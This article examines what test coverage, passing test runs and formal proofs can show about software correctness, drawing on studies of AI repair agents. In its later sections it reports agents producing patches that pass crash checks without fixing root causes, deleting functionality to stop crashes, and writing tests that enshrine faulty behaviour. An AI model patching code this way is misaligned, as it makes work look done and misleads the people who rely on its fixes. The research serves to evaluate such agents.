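Suppose someone deletes the tests' assertions, the lines that compare the fee with the correct amount. The tests still run the program for days 10 and 40, so coverage stays at 100%. But they would pass even if the fee were $5,000 or minus $5, and would fail only if the program crashed or got stuck in an endless loop.

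Many teams have code that their tests run but barely check. Krafczyk and Schmid (2026), in *Reproducible Automated Program Repair Is Hard*, found examples in Defects4J, a widely used collection of real faults from open-source Java projects with the developers' fixes and tests. They deleted one statement at a time from 655 faulty programs, choosing statements that a failing test had executed. In 69 cases, a single deletion made every test pass. The developers' own fix consisted only of deletions in ten of those cases, so the deletion was very likely wrong in the other 59.

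One of the 59 involved code that prints the name of an option's argument in a help message. The developers had corrected the condition for printing the name. Deleting the printing code also satisfied the tests, because none of them checked that it worked, even though a coverage tool would have counted it as covered.

To add the missing assertions, somebody has to know the right output for each input. The difficulty of working this out is called the oracle problem. It is small for the library, which has a written rule and simple arithmetic. But for a program that plans delivery routes or forecasts demand, working out the right answer independently may take a second program as complicated as the first. Fuzzing avoids the problem by checking only for crashes. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that running more tests samples more of a program's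 behaviour but doesn't by itself verify the expected results.

A tool that takes expected results from the program itself can record a fault as correct behavior. After reading the library's code, it could add a test at day 30, the value the other tests missed, and record $0 as the right fee. The test would pass until somebody repaired the fault. It would then fail, making the correct patch look like a regression.

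Language models make this mistake on real code. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) describes a Java method that should report whether two pieces of text have the same content. A faulty version reported that "abc" differed from "abc" when Java stored the second copy in a different type of object. A model wrote a test requiring the answer "different" when it saw the faulty version, and one requiring "same" when it saw the corrected version with the same prompt template.

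### Faults that coverage cannot register

Coverage is a fraction of the code that exists, under the conditions in which the tests happened to run it. The library could have 100% coverage, with sound assertions, and still have any of these problems:

- The library promised that children would never pay, but nobody wrote code for that rule. Missing code has no lines to cover.
- The committee that set the policy meant day 21, and the developer who wrote both the program and the tests misread it.
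- Nobody tried day 30, a negative number of days or a book that has been missing for nine years.
- Two librarians scan the same book at the same moment and the program charges the borrower twice. Tests that process one return at a time run the same lines without causing the fault.
- Records from the library's previous system have blank due dates, and the made-up records in the tests don't.
- The tests use a stand-in for the payment company that accepts every charge, but the real company sometimes refuses one or takes a minute to answer.
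- The program handles ten test records instantly but needs 30 hours for the nightly run over every loan.
- A borrower can cancel somebody else's fee by changing an account number in a web address.

More tests could catch most of these, but leaving those tests out would not lower the coverage figure. Several matter more for AI repair than for ordinary development. Fixing a security fault often means adding a missing check, and the program could have had full coverage without that check.

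### Whether coverage predicts fault detection

Coverage could still be a rough guide to how many faults a team's tests find, because teams that write thorough tests may also tend to have high coverage. Researchers have argued for decades about whether it is.

The best-known sceptical result comes from *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014). Inozemtseva and Holmes reviewed twelve earlier studies, eight of which had found some relationship between coverage and fault detection that did not depend on the number of tests. But most of those studies used small programs. Inozemtseva and Holmes took five Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines and drew at random from the developers' own tests to build 31,000 test suites of set sizes, from 3 to 3,000 tests. They measured each suite's statement, decision and modified condition coverage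 (a close relative of MC/DC), and its effectiveness by mutation testing, which counts how many small, deliberately planted faults a suite detects.

Kendall's tau is 1 if ranking the test suites by coverage gives the same order as ranking them by effectiveness, and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Across suites of all sizes, tau was between 0.79 and 0.95. Part of this correlation is due to size, since a suite of 1,000 tests will usually run more code and catch more faults than a suite of ten. Comparing only suites of the same size always lowered the correlation, typically to a low or moderate level. For Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the suite size and the kind of coverage. For Joda Time, a date and time library, it fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero.

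The results also depended on how the researchers counted planted faults. One measure was the share of all planted faults that a suite caught. This is inherently linked to coverage, because a suite can't catch a fault in code it doesn't run. The other measure included only faults in code the suite ran, so it better reflects how carefully the suite checked that code. With suite size fixed, coverage generally had a moderate correlation with the first measure and a low correlation with the second. So although coverage was a fair guide to how much of the program a suite ran, it was a poor guide to how well the suite checked that code.

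*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), which Gopinath and colleagues presented at the same conference, reached a more favourable conclusion. It compared the existing test suites of many open-source Java projects, because a developer normally has one suite to judge and seldom has to choose among thousands. Statement coverage predicted how many planted faults a suite would detect better than block, branch or path coverage did. Adding the number of tests to the statistical model did not improve its predictions.

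Gopinath and Holmes later worked together to try to settle the disagreement in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). The paper argues that holding suite size fixed was a mistake. Developers don't set out to write a fixed number of tests or pick them at random. Coverage and size also rise together so closely that fixing size removes much of the variation in coverage. This inevitably weakens the correlation between coverage and fault detection, so the weaker correlation doesn't show that size was the real cause.

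Their other statistical objection concerns studies that record only whether a test suite finds one particular real fault. The correlation between a yes-or-no result and a continuous, normally distributed measure cannot reach 1. If half the suites find the fault, the highest possible value is about 0.8. If 90% find it, the limit is 0.58, so even a perfect relationship would look moderate. This seriously weakens a 2018 study by Papadakis and colleagues, which related mutation scores to individual real faults. It is a smaller problem for Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured effectiveness as the proportion of many planted faults that a suite found.

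Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to how people use coverage. For each of 231 real faults in Defects4J, they built suites from the developers' collection of tests, adding one test at a time and only if it covered something new. These suites were more likely to detect the fault than random suites of the same size. On average, they also did at least as well as suites chosen to catch more planted faults, until they had covered everything the full collection could cover. After that point, no remaining test could add coverage, so only planted faults could still guide the choice.

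In the same experiment, Chen and colleagues cut suites that detected the fault down to smaller ones with the same coverage. The smaller suites were substantially less likely to detect the fault. Tests that don't raise the coverage figure can still catch faults, as a test at day 30 would for the library, so it is risky to stop adding tests once coverage is full.

Studies of working software have had mixed results. According to *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026), Kochhar and colleagues found a moderate correlation between coverage and the detection of real faults in one large system and a strong one in another, while Chekam and colleagues found that detection rose markedly only once coverage was high. Inozemtseva and Holmes could have missed such an effect because their random test suites rarely had very high coverage. *On the Relation Between Unit Testing and Code Quality* (2019)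 found fewer defects in better-covered code across 680 data points, but statement coverage accounted for only 2.9% of the variation in defects and branch coverage for 3.6%. These figures could understate the value of testing if developers write more tests for the code they expect to break.

Zhao and colleagues produced the results most relevant to AI repair. They had 11 language models write 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods, each with a known real fault and a fix. In one arrangement, which imitates writing regression tests for working code, a model saw the corrected method, and a test counted as successful if it passed on that version and failed on the faulty one. Models whose tests had higher average branch coverage detected more of the faults. The correlation was strong, at 0.86 (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship), though it rests on only 13 model settings. Among suites written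 by the same model, however, the correlation between coverage and detection was typically below 0.2.

In the other arrangement, the models were given the faulty method, and coverage was only weakly related to fault detection however Zhao and colleagues grouped the results. An agent that writes a patch and then writes tests by reading its own code may be in this position, since the patch may be wrong. High coverage from those tests is little reason to believe the patch is correct.

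Coverage also does little to distinguish test suites when nearly all of them score close to 100%. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) reports such a case, in which the share of planted faults detected varied and had a correlation of 0.11 with line coverage. Suites with more assertions detected a somewhat smaller share of the planted faults, perhaps because models write more assertions for classes that are harder to test.

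The evidence supports using coverage to decide where to add the next test, but gives much less support for using it as a pass mark. Low coverage is a good reason to distrust a test suite, but a rise from 85% to 95% doesn't show that the suite can replace a reviewer.

### Coverage of the changed lines

Coverage is most reliable for identifying code that has not been tested. If no test runs a line, the tests cannot have checked what that line does. A coverage report is therefore most useful to somebody deciding whether to merge a patch when it shows which changed lines no test has run.

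A project-wide coverage percentage can hide whether tests run the lines a patch changes. Suppose a program has 100,000 lines, of which tests cover 90,000, and an agent adds 20 lines that no test runs. Coverage falls from 90% to 89.98%, which most reports would round to 90%, but coverage of the changed lines is 0%. A rule requiring tests to cover changed lines would stop this patch, and a reviewer could then ask for a test or read those 20 lines closely.

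The late-fee program shows that tests can fully cover a changed line without checking that the change is correct. The correct patch replaces "more than 30" with "30 or more". The existing tests at days 10 and 40 run that line with both outcomes, so its coverage is 100%. But they passed before the patch and would also pass if the agent had changed the limit to 20 or 35. The patch needs a test at day 30 that fails on the old program and passes on the new one, and a test at day 29 to check that the fee doesn't start too early. Wu and colleagues note that TDD-Bench, a benchmark for tests written from reports of faults, reports coverage of the changed code separately from whether the tests go from failing to passing. A merge rule could require both coverage and a test that goes from failing to passing.

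A patch that only deletes code has to be checked another way, because it leaves no new lines to cover. If an agent stops a crash by removing the exemption check, project-wide coverage may even rise. A patch can also break distant code that relied on the old behaviour. Coverage of the changed lines helps find patches that nobody has tested, but a patch with high coverage may still be wrong.

### Why aviation requires MC/DC

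Aviation has one of the strictest coverage requirements in regular use. DO-178C, a guidance document for aircraft software, assigns each piece of software a level according to how serious its failure would be. According to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025), Level A software, such as flight-control software, needs modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Level B needs decision coverage, Level C needs statement coverage, and Level D needs none of these. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) treats DO-178C as an acceptable way, but not the only way, to show that software complies with the agency's rules.

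MC/DC is a compromise. Testing every combination of conditions would be more thorough, but some decisions in aircraft software have far too many conditions for that. Hayhurst and colleagues report that, of about 20,000 logical expressions in five Level A systems from 1995, 81% had a single condition, for which MC/DC requires no more than decision coverage. But more than 70 had at least 11 conditions, and two had 36 or more. MC/DC requires evidence that each condition has its proper effect, and the number of tests needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of conditions.

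Inozemtseva and Holmes suggested that this requirement may raise costs without necessarily improving quality. In their data the three kinds of coverage rose and fell almost together, so the strictest added little information. Their doubt is reasonable for ordinary Java programs but may not apply to software with dozens of conditions in one decision. Even in Java tests, the three kinds don't always move together. In Zhao and colleagues' model-written suites, the correlation between modified condition coverage and the simpler kinds was sometimes weak, depending on how they combined the results.

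DO-178C also uses coverage to find missing tests, unwritten requirements and functions the program shouldn't have, a use that those studies didn't examine. Engineers must first write tests from the requirements, covering both normal operation and abnormal inputs, and show that every requirement has tests. They then measure how much of the code those tests ran. Uncovered code may point to any of the three problems, and engineers have to find out which. They can't just read the uncovered code and write a test that runs it, because any extra test must also come from a requirement.

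This order of work deals with two weaknesses of coverage shown in the library example. A tester who starts from "a fee is due from day 30" has an obvious reason to try day 30 and will expect a fee of $5, whatever the code does. If the code omits the exemption for children, a test of that requirement will fail. MC/DC would reveal neither fault, and DO-178C doesn't rely on it to do so.

The guidance also requires engineers to be able to trace each requirement to its code and tests, and back again. At Level A, they must also account for differences between the source code and the machine instructions produced from it, and analyse how components pass data and control to one another. *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015) describes both tasks as having been difficult because few tools supported them.

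When a company modifies approved software, the FAA also expects a change impact analysis, which identifies what the change affects and what further verification it needs. A one-character patch from a repair agent would need this analysis even if existing tests already covered the changed line.

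## What a passing test run can prove

Coverage describes which code the tests ran. In the test results, a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass. If one test fails and its oracle is right, the program has a fault, even if a thousand other tests pass. Those passes show only that the program handled those thousand cases correctly, and it may still get the next one wrong.

Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) contains the best-known statement of this limit, that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, used the example of a machine at his university whose manual described a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, would have taken more than 10,000 years at tens of microseconds per multiplication. The circuit would only carry out a tiny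 fraction of those multiplications, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so its users needed all of them to be right. Dijkstra concluded that nobody could establish this from the outside, and that a convincing argument has to use the mechanism's internal structure.

The remark has exceptions, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. Tests prove a program correct for the inputs they cover, and sometimes they can cover every input. A function that takes one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a computer running a million tests a second would test them all in 72 minutes. With two such numbers, the same computer would need about 585,000 years. Exhaustive testing also works only if the program always gives the same answer to the same input, which isn't true of a program that depends on timing or stored data.

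Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, worked out when a smaller set of tests would be enough. They set two conditions for the rule used to choose tests, and Zhu, Hall and May (1997) explain both in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*. A rule is reliable if all the test sets that satisfy it produce the same result, pass or fail. It is valid if, whenever the program is wrong, at least one of those sets would expose an error. If a rule is both reliable and valid, one passing test set proves the program correct. If the program had an error, at least one set would fail, and because all the sets produce the same result, this one would have failed too.

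Branch coverage is not reliable for the late-fee program, because the pair of tests at days 10 and 40 passes while the pair at days 30 and 40 fails. Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example that running every statement, condition or path usually isn't enough either. According to Zhu and colleagues, researchers soon found that no rule a computer could apply meets both conditions. The theorem therefore defines a sufficient set of tests but gives no general way to find one.

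### How many clean runs support a claim

Testing can still help a team estimate an upper limit on how often a program fails. Suppose each use of the program has the same unknown probability *p* of failing, and a team tests *n* uses picked at random from real ones. The chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 passes in a row would be just under 5%. So a team that sees 3,000 passes in a row has good reason to believe that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

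In general, after *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability *p* is about 3/*n*. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*. If one of the tests fails and the team doesn't change the program, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

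| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on failures | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit, so the program's true failure rate may be far lower, or even zero. It limits how often the program fails but not how much harm each failure does, so 100 failures a day could mean 100 misspelt greetings or 100 deleted accounts. The 95% means that a program with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. It is not the probability that this program's failure rate is below the bound, which also depends on what the team knew about the program beforehand.

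### Why testing alone can't show very high reliability

For software that runs continuously, engineers count hours instead of uses. The most quoted requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same formula, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even this requirement leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The requirement officially excluded software faults, an exemption they considered unreasonable.

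Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years when testing one copy, and still 114 years when testing 10,000.

They then looked for ways around the problem, such as extrapolating from the record of debugging. In an earlier experiment that they reanalysed, the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 as testers removed its first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 bugs. But across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last necessary bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish because the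 faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later ones take longer to find and removing them improves reliability less.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Engineers can rely on that figure only if they can show that the versions fail independently, but shared failures could be far too rare to observe in testing and still too common for an aircraft. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The same problem arises with AI reviewers that share blind spots.

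The impossibility applies to systems that process many inputs an hour, such as flight controls. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a day, and testers could simulate each in a tenth of a second, their expected wait for a failure would drop to 1.3 years.

Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone with no prior opinion of a program should expect after watching it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. On their analysis, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but a 95% chance of lasting only another 53. Claiming much more requires a strong, well-founded prior belief that the program is good. Otherwise, engineers can design the surrounding system to depend less on the software. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not let engineers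 assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. 30,000 tests can support that level, and separate safety equipment had to provide any further reliability the system needed.

People have since credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate that anyone can demonstrate. In a 2011 article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they deny this and say the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Cheaper computers have moved the limit, since a million simulated copies could run for a total of three billion hours in about four months. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the oracle, which judges whether each result is correct, can be trusted.

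### Adding evidence from outside the test run

In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) proposed a way to use such prior evidence. They begin with the probability that the software has no dangerous faults. Software without faults never fails, so the chance that the software survives any number of uses is at least this probability. Testing only has to address the possibility that a fault exists.

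Suppose careful development justifies 90% confidence that a program is free of faults, and it then runs for a year without failing. To predict the next year, we also need to know how often a fault would make it fail. Nobody knows that, so we can assume the worst case, which is a fault that had about an even chance of causing no failure in the first year. The chance of a second clean year is still 97%, compared with 50% for somebody who started with no opinion. The chance of ten more clean years is 93%.

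Rushby and colleagues use this argument to explain how regulators can reasonably approve an airliner after perhaps a thousand test flights, even though the type may make tens of millions. At first, regulators need confidence only in the first few months of flying with a few aircraft. A clean record then supports confidence in the next few months with a larger fleet. Researchers on self-driving vehicles have since turned this "bootstrapping" into formal policies for staged deployment, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026).

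The 90% figure is the weak point. Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers for an estimate or counting earlier systems that never failed, and concede that both methods have weaknesses. Littlewood and Strigini had already calculated that, if we knew nothing about a development method beforehand, ten successes in ten attempts would justify only about 92% confidence that its next product will succeed. Their calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. If success means having no dangerous faults, it may take many years of use to learn whether an attempt succeeded.

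An assessor can avoid some false precision with conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Zhao (2022) describe in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. The assessor states only what the evidence justifies, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. The method then uses the most pessimistic answer given by any probability distribution consistent with that statement. This protects against an optimistic choice of distribution, but the answer still depends on how well the evidence supports the 80% figure.

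### Why the bound rarely fits ordinary tests

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately, are not a random sample, because developers choose them to cover particular functions and awkward cases. So 3,000 passing unit tests do not show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 real uses will fail. Running the same suite twice does not count as 6,000 tests either.

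A well-chosen unit test can find a fault that thousands of random cases would miss, so unit tests are still worth writing. But estimating a failure rate requires a separate set of cases, such as a random sample of recorded requests. GenProg's web-server experiment replayed 12,000 requests. If a patched program answered that many randomly chosen requests correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 1 in 4,000.

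Past requests are a poor guide to what an attacker will do. Attackers deliberately look for and send inputs that make the software fail, so a vulnerability that ordinary users would trigger once a century can cause harm on the first day. Replaying ordinary traffic against a security patch can help show that legitimate users will not notice a difference, but it gives almost no information about whether the patch fixes the vulnerability.

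The bound also assumes that the oracle recognises every failure. If it recognises only a fraction *d* of them, the bound becomes 3/(*dn*). Suppose a team replays 30,000 requests, checks only for crashes and finds none, but nine failures in ten produce a wrong answer without a crash. The bound on all failures is then 1 in 1,000, not 1 in 10,000. If the team has no idea what share of failures are crashes, it has no useful bound on wrong answers.

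Finally, each test has to be independent of the others. Salako and Zhao give several reasons why failures cluster. Consecutive inputs are often similar, so a program that enters a difficult situation may fail repeatedly, and a first failure can corrupt stored data and cause more. Thirty thousand requests from one Tuesday afternoon are therefore weaker evidence than the same number spread over a year, which would include month-ends and holidays.

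Salako and Zhao found that when an assessor doubts that tests are independent, a perfect record in some scenarios justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures. One explanation is that isolated failures suggest the tests covered varied conditions, while a perfect record could mean the tests were all alike. They also found that if an assessor's initial confidence is too low, further passing tests eventually reduce it.

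### What a new patch does to old evidence

A failure rate applies to one version of a program in one setting, and a patch creates a new version. The old version's test results may not hold for the new one, even if most of the code is the same, because a one-line patch can make a program fail on every use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability. They say the only apparent way to be confident that a fix has introduced no new fault is to run the new version for a long time without seeing one.

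How long it takes to collect 30,000 uses depends on traffic. A program with 2,000 uses a day needs 15 days, so if an agent patches it daily, no version will last long enough. A service with a million uses a day needs only 43 minutes, though use in that period may not represent the rest of the week. Replaying recorded requests before release can shorten the wait if the team has a way to judge the answers.

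An assessor can carry over some old evidence by arguing that the new situation is probably no worse than the old one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that moves to a new operating environment. The assessor begins with 80% confidence in the vehicle's reliability. After 200 clean scenarios in the new environment, confidence is 84% without any earlier evidence, or about 90% with 1,000 clean scenarios from the old environment. Old evidence beyond that adds very little, because the remaining doubt is about whether it still applies. A patch raises the same doubt about old evidence, and an untested claim that the patch is harmless doesn't remove it.

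Some repairs may not be worth this loss of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Even a perfect repair to such a fault barely improves reliability, and a wrong one could cause failures every day. They add that in some large systems, the next fix eventually becomes as likely to make the program worse as better. When an agent finds a fault that no user has ever met, leaving it alone may be safer unless an attacker could exploit it or a single failure would be disastrous.

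### What formal proof adds

A formal proof is a mathematical argument that a program satisfies a precise specification, usually for every input the specification allows. It uses the program's structure, as Dijkstra recommended, instead of testing cases one at a time.

Dijkstra gives the example of a loop that goes through a sequence until it reaches a value with some property, such as being above 100. If the sequence contains such a value, we can prove that the loop always stops at the first one. The loop moves on only when the current value lacks the property, so every value it has skipped lacks it. When the loop stops, the current value has the property and none of the earlier ones do. This argument covers every such sequence. Dijkstra's full proof was much longer, and he admitted that its "pomp and length" infuriated him.

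Software can check a proof step by step, and the check is the same whether a person or an AI agent wrote the proof. A team can therefore use an agent's proof without trusting the agent. Proof is also especially useful when programs change often. If the agent patches the program and the checker accepts a proof for the new version, the guarantee covers that version immediately, without waiting for 30,000 clean uses.

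Somebody still has to get the specification right. If an agent is asked to write a program that sorts a list of customers, and the specification requires only that the output be in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the agent can prove that it does. Adding the requirement that the output contain exactly the same customers rules this out. A reader can quickly spot the omission in a sorting program's specification, but a payroll system has hundreds of rules, some of which may exist only in the memory of the person who runs it. A person who stops reading patches because they come with proofs needs to read the specifications instead, including any changes the agent makes to them.

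A proof also depends on a model of the world in which the program runs. Littlewood and Strigini consider this a more fundamental problem than mistakes in the proof, because proofs apply to a formal description and not to the product in use. For example, a proof about a program that averages two numbers may assume that integers can be any size, but on a real computer the sum of two large numbers can exceed the space available and produce a negative result. A proof that no customer pays twice may assume that the payment company never processes the same message twice. Tests in realistic conditions remain useful because they can expose such assumptions.

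The checker may also accept a faulty proof, or the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, may mistranslate a correct program. Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to greatly reduce errors in proofs. But they noted that if a proof is wrong, the program's failure rate is unknown and could be very low or very high.

Many useful proofs cover only part of what a program should do. A proof that a program never writes outside its own memory rules out a family of security faults, including ones that no fuzzer has triggered, but the program could still send every invoice to the wrong address. For someone deciding whether to release a patch without human approval, it matters whether the proved property covers the harm they are worried about.

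In the approach of Rushby and colleagues, a proof can support the initial belief that a program has no dangerous faults, and clean operation then guards against the chance that the belief is wrong. To quantify that belief, an assessor would want to know how often "proved" properties later turned out to be false. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting this information. An organisation that accepts proofs from AI agents could collect it for its own programs by recording each failure that a proof should have ruled out and whether the mistake lay in the specification, the assumptions or the tools.

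## How often AI patches that pass the tests are wrong

Researchers counted wrong patches that pass their tests well before AI agents wrote any. Wu and colleagues summarise a 2015 study in which Qi and colleagues re-ran archived patches from early repair systems like GenProg. Some of the patches had never really passed, because the test scripts checked only a weak substitute for the program's output. In the experiments on PHP, a programming language, the patched program even helped determine whether its own tests passed. Other patches did pass their tests but still broke the software.

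In the same year, Smith and colleagues repaired small programs using one set of tests and then judged the repairs with an independent set. Repairs made using stronger tests did better on the independent set. Like the automated tools, novice programmers also wrote patches that passed the tests they had worked from but failed others.

Recent studies of AI agents take patches that have passed some check, apply a stricter one and count the failures. The failure rates run from 8% to more than half, depending on which patches the researchers chose and how strict each check was.

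### Security patches that stop one crash

A common way to check a security patch is to run an input known to trigger the vulnerability (a proof of concept) and see whether the program still crashes. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why this isn't enough, using a real fault in mruby, a lightweight version of the Ruby programming language.

mruby has a compiler, which translates a program into simple instructions, and a virtual machine, which carries them out. The two must agree on how to pass arguments, the values that a function works on. If there are up to 14 arguments, the compiler passes them separately. If there are 15 or more, it packs them into a list and passes the list. The virtual machine counts the arguments to work out whether to expect a list.

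In one kind of assignment, the compiler has to pass two extra values along with the ordinary arguments, so it should start packing arguments into a list once there are 13. A wrong number in its code set this threshold too high, so with 13 arguments it passed 15 separate values. Given a count of 15, the virtual machine treated the first value as a list and read memory it should not have accessed.

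The developers corrected the compiler, but an AI agent instead added a check at the point where the virtual machine had crashed, so that it would unpack the first value only if that value was a list. The proof-of-concept input no longer crashed the program, so the patch passed. But the compiler still had the bug, and other parts of the virtual machine had no such check, so a similar assignment to part of an array still caused the memory error. And if the first argument was a list, the virtual machine treated that list's contents as the full set of arguments, and the program gave a wrong answer with no error message.

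Patches like this are common. The mruby fault comes from SEC-bench, a collection of 300 public vulnerabilities. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed the single-input check on 97.3% of them. In 92 of the tasks, the developers' fix was outside the functions listed in the crash report, yet in 64% of those tasks Codex passed with a patch that changed a listed function. Some successes may also have come from memory, since about a quarter of the patches from three agents closely matched the developers' published fixes, which the models could have seen in training.

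PatchBench, built by Shen and colleagues, has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. Each vulnerability has to be fixed outside the functions in the crash report, so patching only those functions isn't enough. The researchers moved each old vulnerability into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code, so that an agent couldn't succeed by reproducing the published fix. They also prepared a reference patch for each task by hand, because they found that changes labelled as security fixes didn't always remove the cause.

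PatchBench checks both security and behaviour. To check security, it uses fuzzing to produce variants of the crashing input, typically a few dozen, and the patched program must reject or process every one without a memory error. To check behaviour, it uses fuzzing to produce harmless inputs, and the patched program must handle them with no new memory errors and give the same output as a program with the reference patch. The patched program must also pass all the project's own tests that the reference version passes.

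Across 11 agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the original crash, but the agents solved only 45.3% of the tasks. So about 45% of the patches that would have passed the usual check failed the fuller checks. The table shows eight of the agents, and its last column is calculated from the published rates. OpenHands is an open-source agent that can run different companies' models.

| Agent and model | Stopped the original crash | Passed every check | Share of crash-stopping patches that failed a fuller check |
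|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% | 39% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 58.2% | 41% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% | 42% |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 47.9% | 48% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 44.1% | 43% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% | 56% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 38.0% | 56% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 31.5% | 46% |

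The number of original crashes an agent stops is a poor guide to how good it is. OpenHands stopped far more crashes with GPT-5 than with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but solved slightly fewer tasks. Newer models helped. Among patches that stopped the crash, the share that failed fell from 56% to 41% when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-5 in the same agent.

Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 a task only lifted Codex's score from 59.2% to 61.5%, and 67 tasks went unsolved by all 11 agents. It isn't obvious that clearer instructions would help either, since the prompt already told every agent to fix the root cause and keep the program working correctly.

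Codex wrote 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed a fuller check. In 41 of them, it added a safeguard near the crash, such as a size limit, that other inputs could get around. Some agents' patches did more damage. In nDPI, which identifies types of network traffic, an agent called Buttercup prevented a memory overflow by deleting all the code that extracted details of encrypted connections. In assimp, which reads 3D models, Claude Code prevented an overflow by rewriting a loop, but the new loop changed the number of faces in the resulting model.

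Comparing outputs with a reference could fail a good patch that behaves differently for a legitimate reason. To check for this, Shen and colleagues read the 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison, and found that none had fixed the vulnerability. They also found that about 7% of the Codex patches that passed every check only partly fixed the cause, so the pass rates are, if anything, slightly too high.

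However, PatchBench's tasks are harder than usual. It contains only cases where the fix lies outside the functions in the crash report, which was true of fewer than a third of the tasks in SEC-bench. The share of wrong patches is probably lower for ordinary vulnerabilities, though these results don't show by how much.

### Patches that experts rejected in the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, a research agency of the US defence department, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025, a contest for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. In the final, the systems worked on open-source C and Java projects containing 63 vulnerabilities, most of which the organisers had written for the contest. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results and tried two simpler agents, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, on the same vulnerabilities. MultiRetrieval is a minimal agent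 that searches the code, writes a patch and tries again if the patch fails. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

Each patch had to compile, stop the crash and pass the project's functional tests. Experts then reviewed the patches that passed and rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code (38%) and 26 of 57 from MultiRetrieval (46%). Running the project's existing regression tests was not enough to catch the errors in these patches.

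Many of the rejected patches changed something that no test checked. In an image library, one patch stopped a crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. In a library that unpacks archives, a patch that should only have checked where links pointed also rewrote them. Agents often dealt with infinite loops by limiting the number of repetitions without fixing the cause. Another patch removed a line that released memory, creating a leak.

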